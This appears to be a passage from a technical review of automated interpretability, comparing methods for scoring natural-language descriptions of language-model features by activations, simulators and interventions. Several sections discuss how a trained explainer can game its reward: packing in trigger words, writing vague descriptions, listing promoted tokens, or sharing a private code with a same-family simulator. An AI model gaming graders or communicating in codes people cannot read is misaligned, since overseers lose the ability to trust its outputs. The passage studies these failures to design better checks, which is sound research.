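He and colleagues checked for vagueness without using activations. They took 2,000 features of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, none of them used in training, and measured how similar each pair's directions were and how similar their descriptions were. To compare descriptions, they converted each one to a vector with an embedding model (a model trained to give similar texts similar vectors). Among the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions, they counted a pair as a collision if its descriptions were among the 10% most similar of all pairs.

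| Source of descriptions | Collision rate among distant pairs | Average text similarity of distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia, written by Claude | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

If the wording of descriptions had nothing to do with the features' directions, the collision rate would be 10%. The default descriptions do worse than that, which may be partly because they use stock phrases. In an example from He and colleagues, Neuronpedia describes one feature as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and another as "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer describes the first as HTML and CSS styling and the second as code for filling and migrating databases.

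SAEExplainer improves on the defaults by 77% in collision rate but by only 19% in average similarity (the second column), which is closer to a measure of vagueness. The cut-off for a collision comes from each method's own descriptions, so a method that was equally vague about everything could still have a modest collision rate. Average similarity has no such cut-off. Neither number measures accuracy. A description full of invented details would also look distinct from the others, so the test is only useful alongside one that uses activations. SAEExplainer's reward doesn't compare features, so the improvement is at least unlikely to come from training on the test.

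As a simpler check, EleutherAI had the scoring model judge features using random descriptions. This shows how much of a score comes from the texts alone. A vague description that scores barely higher than a random one contributes very little to its score.

### Lists of trigger words

Two of the examples that He and colleagues chose to display can be read in opposite ways. One is a feature at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. SAEExplainer described it as references to the Dart programming language, and named the "dart:core" library, a particular Flutter file, the "Zone" class, "async" and "Future". A model then used this description to write a sentence of about twenty words that included all of those terms. The feature's activation on that sentence was 135.54, while the highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia was 80.589.

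The other case is a Llama feature that SAEExplainer described as film titles containing the word "Hates". The text generated from this description was about a man writing a list of films, with three invented titles that all contain "Hates". It produced an activation of 12.44, against a recorded maximum of 2.969. In both cases, text generated from the competing description produced an activation of 0. That description was Neuronpedia's default for the first feature and GPT-5's for the second.

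He et al. take the high activations as proof that the descriptions identify the exact trigger, and they say that exceeding the recorded maximum confirms that the method "transcends the limitations of external proxies". The zeros support part of this. A list of the wrong words would not have activated the features, so the descriptions must contain something right.

But the recorded maximum is only the highest value in a finite sample of ordinary text, and a generated text that goes 1.7 or 4.2 times higher is unlike anything in that sample. The simplest explanation is that the description supplied trigger words and the writing model packed them in more densely than people do. SAEExplainer's prompt for training texts encourages this by calling for specific terminology and "high semantic density" in 15 to 30 words. On this reading, the activation of 12.44 is good evidence that "Hates" matters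 but very weak evidence about film titles, because the text never uses "hates" outside a title.

GPT-5 described the same feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". He et al. call this a spurious concept, but "hates" is such a verb, so the description is too broad, just as "animal" is too broad for the pet neuron. The description's test sentence used "checks", "signs" and "sends" instead of "hates".

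Two controls would help decide between the readings: a text that expresses the concept without the listed words, and a text that uses the listed words where the concept is absent. For the "Hates" feature, these could be a mention of a film called *The Dog Loathes Mondays* and an ordinary sentence about someone who hates Mondays. The human test of SAEExplainer indirectly supports the authors' reading because it used real activating texts, but it has no separate results for descriptions that contain lists.

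No one has measured how often this failure occurs. Among the 17 further descriptions that He and colleagues print as examples, all six for Gemma-2-27B quote specific trigger words, such as "wifi", "ssid" and "wireless" for a feature about wireless networks, while none of the eleven for the two smaller models do. He and colleagues chose these examples, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the quoting is. The reward may not have caused it either, because each explainer learned to imitate existing descriptions during the warm-up, and the ones for Gemma-2-27B may already have quoted trigger words.

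Increasing the number of candidates per feature raised generative accuracy but lowered the output score, which is better evidence that the reward plays some part. He and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of candidates favours winners with higher activations, which narrows the description's meaning, while specific trigger words keep the input score steady. They did not count trigger words, so this explanation is still a conjecture. The gap between activating and non-activating texts was largest with six candidates and smaller with ten.

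A list of tokens is sometimes a complete description, because some features respond to a few fixed tokens regardless of context. Describing such a feature in terms of themes would be an embellishment. To find these features, EleutherAI selected those with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. For each of those tokens, it built two nonsense sentences from the token and 19 random ones, then measured how often the feature was still active. Among 1,000 features from the odd-numbered layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of those in the early layers passed.

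The list for L31/N8883 ("ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and so on), which scored 0.86, falls in between. Its score comes from excerpts the explainer never saw, so the list was not merely memorised from the exemplars. The list also includes "aty" and "EB", which don't contain "ab". A person would probably prefer "word pieces containing *ab*", which is shorter and covers new cases, but a simulator that matches strings may do better with the list. EleutherAI's scrambling test would show whether the context matters.

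Meng and colleagues addressed lists when they filtered training data for SAEVerbalizer. Under their first-stage prompt, a comma-separated list matches an example if any one item fits. That rule alone would favour long lists, but a separate specificity rating counteracts it. The judge may give at most 2 out of 5 to broad lists of unrelated words, or to labels such as "sentence endings", unless the marked tokens share a more concrete role that the description names. In the second stage, a list passes only if its items describe "one unified local property". Meng and colleagues read 50 of the surviving pairs and found the descriptions generally consistent with the texts. They did not report how many lists the filter removed, or how often it rejected a good list.

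This filter cleans data for imitation, but the same rating could act as a penalty in a reward. For generation scores, a simpler change is to cap the score at the feature's recorded maximum. A description whose texts reach 135 would then tie with one whose texts reach 81, so the explainer would gain nothing by adding more trigger words. EleutherAI suggests a related test for fuzzing, which replaces the activating words with synonyms that don't activate the feature and checks whether the description rules them out.

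### Meanings that only the explainer and simulator share

An inaccurate or unreadable description can also score well when the same model serves as explainer and simulator. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* argues that the two should be different models, because a shared model could describe a neuron in a code that people can't interpret, or with a concept it has misunderstood, and still decode the description correctly. Misunderstood concepts are the more ordinary problem. For example, a model that wrongly believes a "decapod" is a kind of squid would write "decapods" for a neuron that responds to squid. When simulating the neuron, it would then predict high activations on squid, so the false description would get an excellent score.

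The paper also tested how much a description's score benefits when the model used to produce it and the simulator come from the same family. It describes neurons in image-recognition networks as weighted sums of concepts, for example 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski. One version takes its concepts from human labels on the images. The other uses SigLIP, a type of model that rates how well a text fits an image, to judge which concepts each image contains. The simulator was a larger SigLIP model. The paper then replaced this simulator with a model from the older CLIP family and scored the same descriptions again, along with those of three earlier methods.

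| Description method | Concepts come from | ResNet-50, SigLIP → CLIP | ResNet-18, SigLIP → CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | SigLIP | 0.377 → 0.296 (−22%) | 0.437 → 0.315 (−28%) |
| Weighted sums | Human labels | 0.292 → 0.255 (−13%) | 0.339 → 0.283 (−17%) |
| Network Dissection | Human labels | 0.124 → 0.100 (−19%) | 0.204 → 0.163 (−20%) |
| MILAN | Human annotations | 0.092 → 0.079 (−14%) | 0.156 → 0.128 (−18%) |
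| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP | 0.187 → 0.173 (−8%) | 0.221 → 0.195 (−12%) |

Every score fell, which the paper attributes mostly to CLIP being a weaker simulator. The SigLIP-based descriptions lost the most in both networks, and the paper concludes that a related simulator helps. CLIP-Dissect (bottom row) uses a CLIP model to choose its descriptions. It lost the least when a CLIP model did the scoring, so descriptions seem to score best with a simulator from their own family.

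Using a related simulator had a moderate effect. With the related simulator, the SigLIP-based sums scored 29% higher than the label-based ones in both networks. With the CLIP simulator, they scored 16% higher in ResNet-50 and 12% higher in ResNet-18. Around half of the advantage depended on which model did the scoring, but the ranking of the five methods in ResNet-50 didn't change. None of these methods had been optimised against a simulator's score, and an explainer that had been could depend much more on its simulator. Dingeto found a much larger loss after swapping the reconstructor where two models had trained together. The 2024 Llama descriptions were selected using a simulator but not trained jointly with it, and they still scored higher than the human expert's when a second simulator was used.

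A correct description can also score lower because of its vocabulary. Some of the label-based sums contained words such as "leporid", a member of the family that includes rabbits. The word is accurate, but a simulator that has not learned its meaning well may not associate it with rabbits. An explainer trained on that simulator's scores would learn to write "rabbit", which most readers would prefer, but it would also learn to avoid precise technical terms that specialists need.

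*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* adds the requirement that the simulator predict what a person would predict, which using two different models doesn't guarantee. The paper tunes two settings of the simulator on images with human labels, so that its output approximates the probability that a concept is present. This is easy for objects in photographs, but language features would need the human-written activations that Choi and colleagues proposed collecting. Until those exist, the simplest check is a simulator from another model family that isn't used in training. A team that selects descriptions by the average score of two simulators will need a third to find out what the explainer has learned from them.

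## Interventions as a check and as a training signal

Tests built on activations, including those that use a simulator from another model family, can only show whether a description predicts when a feature is active. A description of OpenAI's full-stop neuron could predict every activation without showing whether the neuron counts sentences or prepares the model to write a capital letter.

An intervention can settle such a question. The researcher runs the subject model on a text, sets one activation to a chosen value, changes nothing else, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. If raising the activation makes a capital letter more likely, the neuron promotes capitals. If no setting changes the output, the rest of the model makes no visible use of the neuron on that text, even if it activates regularly. Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between information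 a model encodes and information it uses.

### Writing simulated activations into the network

Bills and colleagues already used an intervention in 2023, alongside the correlation. Atkinson and Feucht call this test, ablation scoring, the gold standard of the two. It begins with the simulator's predictions, as the simulation score does, but then writes them into the subject model in place of the neuron's real activations and measures how far the output moves. Each text $x$ needs three runs: an ordinary one with output $f(x)$, one with the simulated activations, $f_s(x)$, and one in which the neuron always has its average activation, $f_\mu(x)$. The score is

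$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x D\big(f_s(x), f(x)\big)}{\sum_x D\big(f_\mu(x), f(x)\big)}$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. OpenAI used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A score of 1 means that the model behaves as if it still had the real neuron. A score of 0 means that the description is worth no more than the neuron's average.

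The simulated activations also need the right scale, which the correlation does not measure. The procedure therefore writes $c \cdot s + d$ into the network, where $s$ is the simulated activation. OpenAI calculated $c$ and $d$ from the correlation between simulated and real activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* fits them by gradient descent on separate data, which takes more computation and gives noticeably higher scores.

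That paper applied the test to the image classifier ResNet-50, using the absolute change in the classifier's loss as $D$. It scored every neuron in the last block on 10,000 test images, without selecting images that strongly activate the neuron. The last column of the table is estimated from the correlation, as explained below.

| Description method | Correlation | Ablation score | $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$ |
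|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Weighted sums, human labels | 0.292 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Weighted sums, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

Even the best method recovers only about 7% of what is lost when the neuron's average replaces its activations. The paper reports a clear quadratic relationship between the correlation score and the ablation score, which a rough calculation explains. If simulated activations have correlation $r$ with the real ones and the best possible scale, the variance of the remaining error is $1 - r^2$ times the variance of the real activations, so the typical error is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error from using the average. If the loss is proportional to the error, the ablation score is $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about $r^2/2$ when $r$ is small. This estimate closely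 matches the two best methods. It is too low for the others, probably because the average of $r^2$ over many neurons is larger than the square of the average $r$.

OpenAI's version should give higher scores. For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows with the square of the change, so the same reasoning gives a score of about $r^2$. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that most of OpenAI's descriptions still scored close to 0 on randomly chosen text, as expected from correlations near 0.1.

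Ablation scoring therefore mostly agrees with correlation scoring but gives lower scores, so OpenAI's finding that correlation is a reasonable stand-in makes sense. The two can disagree when the tokens that dominate the correlation are not those where the neuron affects the output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* also measured neurons' effects on the output, by setting each ResNet-50 neuron to zero and recording how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on every image.

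| Images included, by strength of activation | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.3% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

MILAN writes its descriptions from the top 15 images. Per image, these have about eight times the average impact, but there are so few that a description based on them covers very little of what the neuron contributes. For example, the neuron whose weighted sum begins with "snowmobile" and "ski" activates most on snow scenes but responds to dogs at lower activations, which methods that look only at the top images miss completely. The impact of neurons in language models may not be spread as evenly, although Choi and colleagues also found behaviour in Llama that depended on neurons at lower activity.

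Ablation scoring does not solve the full-stop problem. A perfect simulation from the description "full stops" would score 1 whether the neuron prepares the model to write a capital letter or counts sentences, because the test measures only whether the predicted activations can replace the real ones. It also does not detect a private code between the explainer and simulator. If both use "harbour" to mean lawsuits, the simulated activations will be right and the model's output will not change.

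### An audit of the best-scored neurons

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct check of the 2023 descriptions. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%).

The audit has an observational part and an interventional part. The observational part treats a description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. It uses two sets of sentences built for each neuron.

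1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. If the neuron stays inactive on one of them, the description has promised too much.
2. They searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fit the description. If they don't, the description has left something out.

They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. The neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.

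When Huang and colleagues fitted an activation threshold for each neuron, instead of counting any value above zero as active, the F1 score rose only to 0.60. Adding neurons with similar descriptions and combining them with a trained linear classifier raised it to 0.73 with 16 neurons. But 16 random neurons with the same kind of classifier reached 0.69, so most of that gain came from the classifier rather than the descriptions.

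The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores, but every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, so there was little variation to correlate with. The result does show that a simulation score of 0.95 is no better a guarantee of a high F1 score than one of 0.8. The recall figure is consistent with the recall bias of simulation scoring because the high-scoring descriptions only had to cover the few excerpts used to score them, while this test drew on a whole corpus.

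Some of the errors have a pattern. The neuron described as "days of the week" activates on days, and also on "Google" and "Facebook", when they follow the word "on". A neuron described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" activates about as strongly on major changes. When Huang and colleagues replaced "negligible" with "drastic" or "tiny" with "enormous", the activations barely changed. For at least 6 of 100 descriptions that they read by hand, the neuron activated on the opposite of the concept described. Most of the missed text, though, had no clear connection to the description and formed a coherent concept of its own, as one would expect from a polysemantic neuron. Descriptions about the form of words, such as spelling, had higher precision (0.78) than the rest (0.62).

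The interventional part uses interchange interventions. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers record a neuron's activation on the sentence about 2000, then run the sentence about 2023 with the neuron set to that activation and look at the answer. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't represent the year in a way the model uses for this task. The accuracy is the share of sentence pairs for which the answer switches as expected.

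They chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, which together covered about 80,000 descriptions, or 27% of the total. For each concept they built two tasks that the model solves perfectly, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and tested 256 pairs of sentences per task. Because a single neuron may carry only a small part of a concept, they intervened on groups of neurons, from the top 1% of a layer to the whole layer. They ranked the neurons in three ways:

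- by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept;
- by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test sentences;
- at random.

Intervening on a whole layer changed the answers in every task, so the MLP layers carry the information. The activation-based ranking placed the relevant neurons near the top. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect. On most tasks, GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as the random ranking, so they would be little help in choosing which neurons to edit. On numbers, they beat chance but stayed far below the activation-based ranking.

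The activation-based ranking had an advantage because it used the test sentences themselves, while the descriptions came from unrelated web text. It is better read as proof that relevant neurons exist than as a fair competitor. The result also depends as much on the neurons as on the descriptions. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and a description of a neuron with no effect of its own can't pass a test of effects, even if it is accurate about when the neuron activates. Each concept also had only two tasks, and a neuron that responds to numbers may be used for something neither task tested. The result therefore supports only the narrow claim that, for GPT-2 XL, a high simulation score gave little or no information about a neuron's role in the model's behaviour.

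### Replacing many features at once

Ablation scoring changes one neuron and leaves thousands of others intact. If descriptions captured everything important about a layer, the model would still work with all of that layer's activations replaced by predictions from the descriptions.

EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* ("nl" is natural language) sets up this test for Gemma 2 9B, using 100 sequences of 64 tokens. It first replaces the model's internal state at layer 11 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This makes the predictions somewhat worse, so EleutherAI treats the result as the ceiling for a simulator. EleutherAI then asks how many of the active features a simulator would have to identify correctly to match it, measured by the model's loss and by the KL divergence from its original predictions.

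*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, from early 2025, replaced part of a transformer with a simulator that read descriptions. The resulting loss was statistically similar to the loss with that part's output set to zero, so by this measure the descriptions and simulator together did no better than removing the part.

A simulator can score well on individual features and still fail to rebuild the model's state, because almost all features are inactive at any given token. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,000 features, of which 50 are active. A simulator that finds 90% of the active features and wrongly marks 1% of the others as active would get 45 right and add about 160 false ones. A state rebuilt from its predictions would contain three or four times as many false features as correct ones. The same simulator would still score well on the excerpts used for simulation scores,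 because they are rich in activating text.

Failure in this test can also come from the simulator alone, so it shows only that nobody can yet run a model on the descriptions, not that they are wrong.

### Descriptions from the output side

An explainer that is given only activating texts has no information about a feature's effect, so one obvious remedy is to provide some. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that do this with the usual one. Its opening example is a feature that activates on text about competition in business and finance and, when amplified, makes the model write about war. Neither fact fully describes it, but together they suggest a feature for terms like "trade war" and "bidding war".

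The first method, vocabulary projection, needs no text at all. A language model turns its final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the state by a matrix $W_U$. The method applies the same step to the feature's direction $d_i$:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm rescales the model's final state. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest values in $w$ and suppresses those with the lowest. GPT-4o mini gets the top and bottom 50 tokens and describes what they have in common.

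The other method, token change, is an actual intervention. It runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, with and without the feature held at a high activation, and averages the change in each token's score over all positions. The explainer then gets the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Unlike vocabulary projection, token change includes whatever later layers do with the feature. For the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B, collecting activations on 25,000 sequences takes about 140 times as much computation as vocabulary projection and about 400 times as much as token change.

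Gur-Arieh and colleagues graded all descriptions with the input score and output score that SAEExplainer's evaluation later adopted. For the output score, they gave the model three open-ended openings such as "I think" and had it write up to 25 tokens while the feature was held at each of four strengths, two positive and two negative. They did the same for two other randomly chosen features. The judge, GPT-4o mini, then picked which of the three sets of twelve texts best fitted the description. The evaluation covered more than 12,000 features and neurons in four models. The table shows their results for three of the feature types, with the input score followed by the output score in each cell, both in percent. Guessing would give an output score of 33%.

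| Source of the description | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP output | GPT-2 Small, internal state | GPT-2 Small, MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| Token change | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| One description from all three kinds of data | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
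| The three descriptions joined together | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

By the input score, descriptions written from activating texts capture what activates a feature far better than descriptions written from output tokens. The output-side methods' advantage on the output score is less clear than Gur-Arieh and colleagues report. They write that these methods score higher for all models and feature types, often by large margins, but in the first two columns of the table, vocabulary projection scores below activating texts, and all the differences between single methods are about the size of the 95% intervals, which are plus or minus 2 to 3 points. The advantage is clearer in the Gemma-2 results.

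Combining the methods improved scores more dependably. For Gemma-2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10% on both scores. In GPT-2 Small, adding output tokens to the activating texts raised even the input score, from 44.4 to about 60. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that format explains part of this gain, since a longer, more detailed description gives the text-writing model more chances to include an activating word. The last two rows of the table are consistent with this. Both use the same three sources, but in the Llama column the joined descriptions score 24 points lower on input and 4 points higher on output.

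The comparison included the descriptions of Llama neurons that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score. These had the highest input score of any method, including the combinations, but a lower output score than the output-side methods. Choosing the best of 25 descriptions by simulation score evidently improved how well they predicted activation, but not how well they described the neurons' effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* provides similar evidence. It scores features by both intervention and activation, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that it found a negative correlation between several activation-based scores and the intervention-based one.

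Three human studies, each of 100 features, partly support the automated scores. In one, six graduate students rated how well descriptions matched a feature's activating texts and its effect on generated text. Descriptions based on activating texts matched those texts better, descriptions based on vocabulary projection matched the effect better, and descriptions based on both did best on each measure. Vocabulary projection did slightly worse on effects than the automated score had suggested. In another study, three students did the language-model judge's task of matching a description to one of three sets of steered texts. A statistical test supported using the model in their place, and the model did better than they did. The task is hard for people because they must judge a feature's effect from a dozen short, slightly odd texts.

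For the third, the researchers themselves compared descriptions from activating texts with descriptions from vocabulary projection, using only those that had passed both automated tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of 100 features |
|---|---|
| Much the same | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output side is a more general version of the input side | 23% |
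| No clear relation | 13% |

For 41% of these features, a description of when the feature is active would also describe its effect, which partly supports the use of simulation scoring. For the rest, even a description with a perfect simulation score could leave out the feature's effect, which a person who wants to steer the model needs to know. For example, one feature in layer 19 activates on references to political events and milestones but promotes tokens about days, weeks and weekends.

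### What a reward based on interventions would involve

The next step would be to train an explainer on such a score. For SAEExplainer, He and colleagues reported output scores but trained it only on activations. Li and colleagues came closer by training models to predict the measured result of replacing an internal state. However, they trained the models to imitate the measured answer and did not use interventions to grade descriptions.

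An output-based reward could reuse SAEExplainer's procedure with a different score. The subject model would write texts with the feature amplified, and a judge would score how well each of the six candidate descriptions fits those texts compared with texts from other features. This would measure whether a reader of the description could recognise the feature's effect, but not whether the description captures when the feature activates. For the business-and-war feature, it would favour "war" over any mention of business. Measuring both would require adding an activation-based score, and the joined descriptions above show that a format that suits one score can hurt the other.

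Most of the compute would go to repeating the judgements, not to generating the steered texts. With Gur-Arieh and colleagues' settings, a feature and its two controls need at most 900 tokens of text, and the same texts can be used for all six descriptions, whereas SAEExplainer's activation score needs four new texts for every description. But each judgement is only right or wrong, so a single one is too noisy to compare descriptions. If the judge matches one description correctly 70% of the time and another 60% of the time, separating them by two standard errors takes about 180 judgements of each, ideally with new texts and new control features every time. With 5,000 features and six descriptions each, that comes to 5.4 million judgements per round, or nearly 5 billion tokens for the judge to read.

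Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output-based evaluation fairly noisy, and the SAEExplainer results show this. On 300 Llama features, the 95% interval for the lead over GPT-5 was 12 points wide for the output score, about 9 for the input score and 7.5 for generative accuracy. The noise matters less in an average over hundreds of features, but a preference pair depends on the scores of two descriptions of one feature. Using the probability the judge gives to the correct set, instead of whether it picked that set, would reduce the noise, and so would dropping pairs whose scores are close.

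The feature must also be amplified enough for the judge to recognise the effect, but not so much that the test measures behaviour in a state the model would never reach on its own. Activation scales differ too much between features for one fixed value, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues fix the size of the effect instead. They find the activation at which the model's next-token prediction differs from its normal prediction, on average over the openings, by a KL divergence of 0.25, and then of 0.5. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* had also fixed the KL divergence. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised the targets to 0.5 and 1 on 800 features, the scores stayed similar but the texts degenerated. At a divergence of 1, a feature described as buying and downloading products made the model write "purchase" over and over.

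Fixing the divergence makes every feature change the output by the same amount, but the change may still be hard to put into words. A feature may spread its effect over thousands of tokens, alter formatting or track a position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their vocabulary-based methods may not work well for positional features. In their main results, the best output score for MLP features was 45 to 50%, compared with about 66% for features of the model's internal state. For GPT-2 Small's MLP features, no method scored above 41%. On such features the judge's choices are close to guesses, and an explainer trained on those choices would be learning from noise. Leaving these features out of training is reasonable, although the explainer would again get no feedback on the features that are hardest to describe.

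An output-based reward would cover more features than an activation-based one. In some Gemma-2 autoencoders, up to 29% of the features are "dead", meaning they never activated on the texts used to study them. An output score can still grade their descriptions because it needs no activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built up to 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 dead features, using the tokens and descriptions from the output-side methods. Of these features, 62% of those in the model's internal state and 9% of those in the MLP layers activated on at least one prompt. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was a start-of-text marker and a single token, so many of the activated features may still have no role in ordinary text.

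An explainer that reads a feature's direction could also game this reward by learning to do something like vocabulary projection internally and listing the promoted tokens. The judge is instructed to look for the description's literal words in the steered texts, so a list would score well. A list is a fair description of a feature whose effect is to promote a few words, but for the business-and-war feature, a reader given only "war, battle, fight" would not know when to expect those words.

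Broad descriptions would do well too. Suppose a description fits the amplified feature and also fits any other feature with probability $q$, and the judge picks at random among the sets that fit. With two random controls, the judge picks correctly with probability

$$(1-q)^2 + q(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{3}q^2 = 1 - q + \tfrac{1}{3}q^2$$

A vague description that fits one feature in ten would still score 90%, and one that fits one in a hundred would score 99%. Noise would hide the difference. As with simulation scores, the remedy is to choose controls that resemble the feature. If the other two sets came from features with similar directions, "technology" would no longer be enough to pick out a feature for wireless networks.

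A judge from the explainer's own model family might also understand hints that a person would miss, and training would reinforce those hints. Intervening on the feature provides a check that a simulator can't, because the result doesn't depend on any reader. If a feature is described as making the model write about war, amplifying it should have a measurable effect, such as a higher probability for "war" after openings that the judge never saw. When a description is specific enough, a program can count the predicted words with and without the feature amplified, so no language model is needed as a judge.
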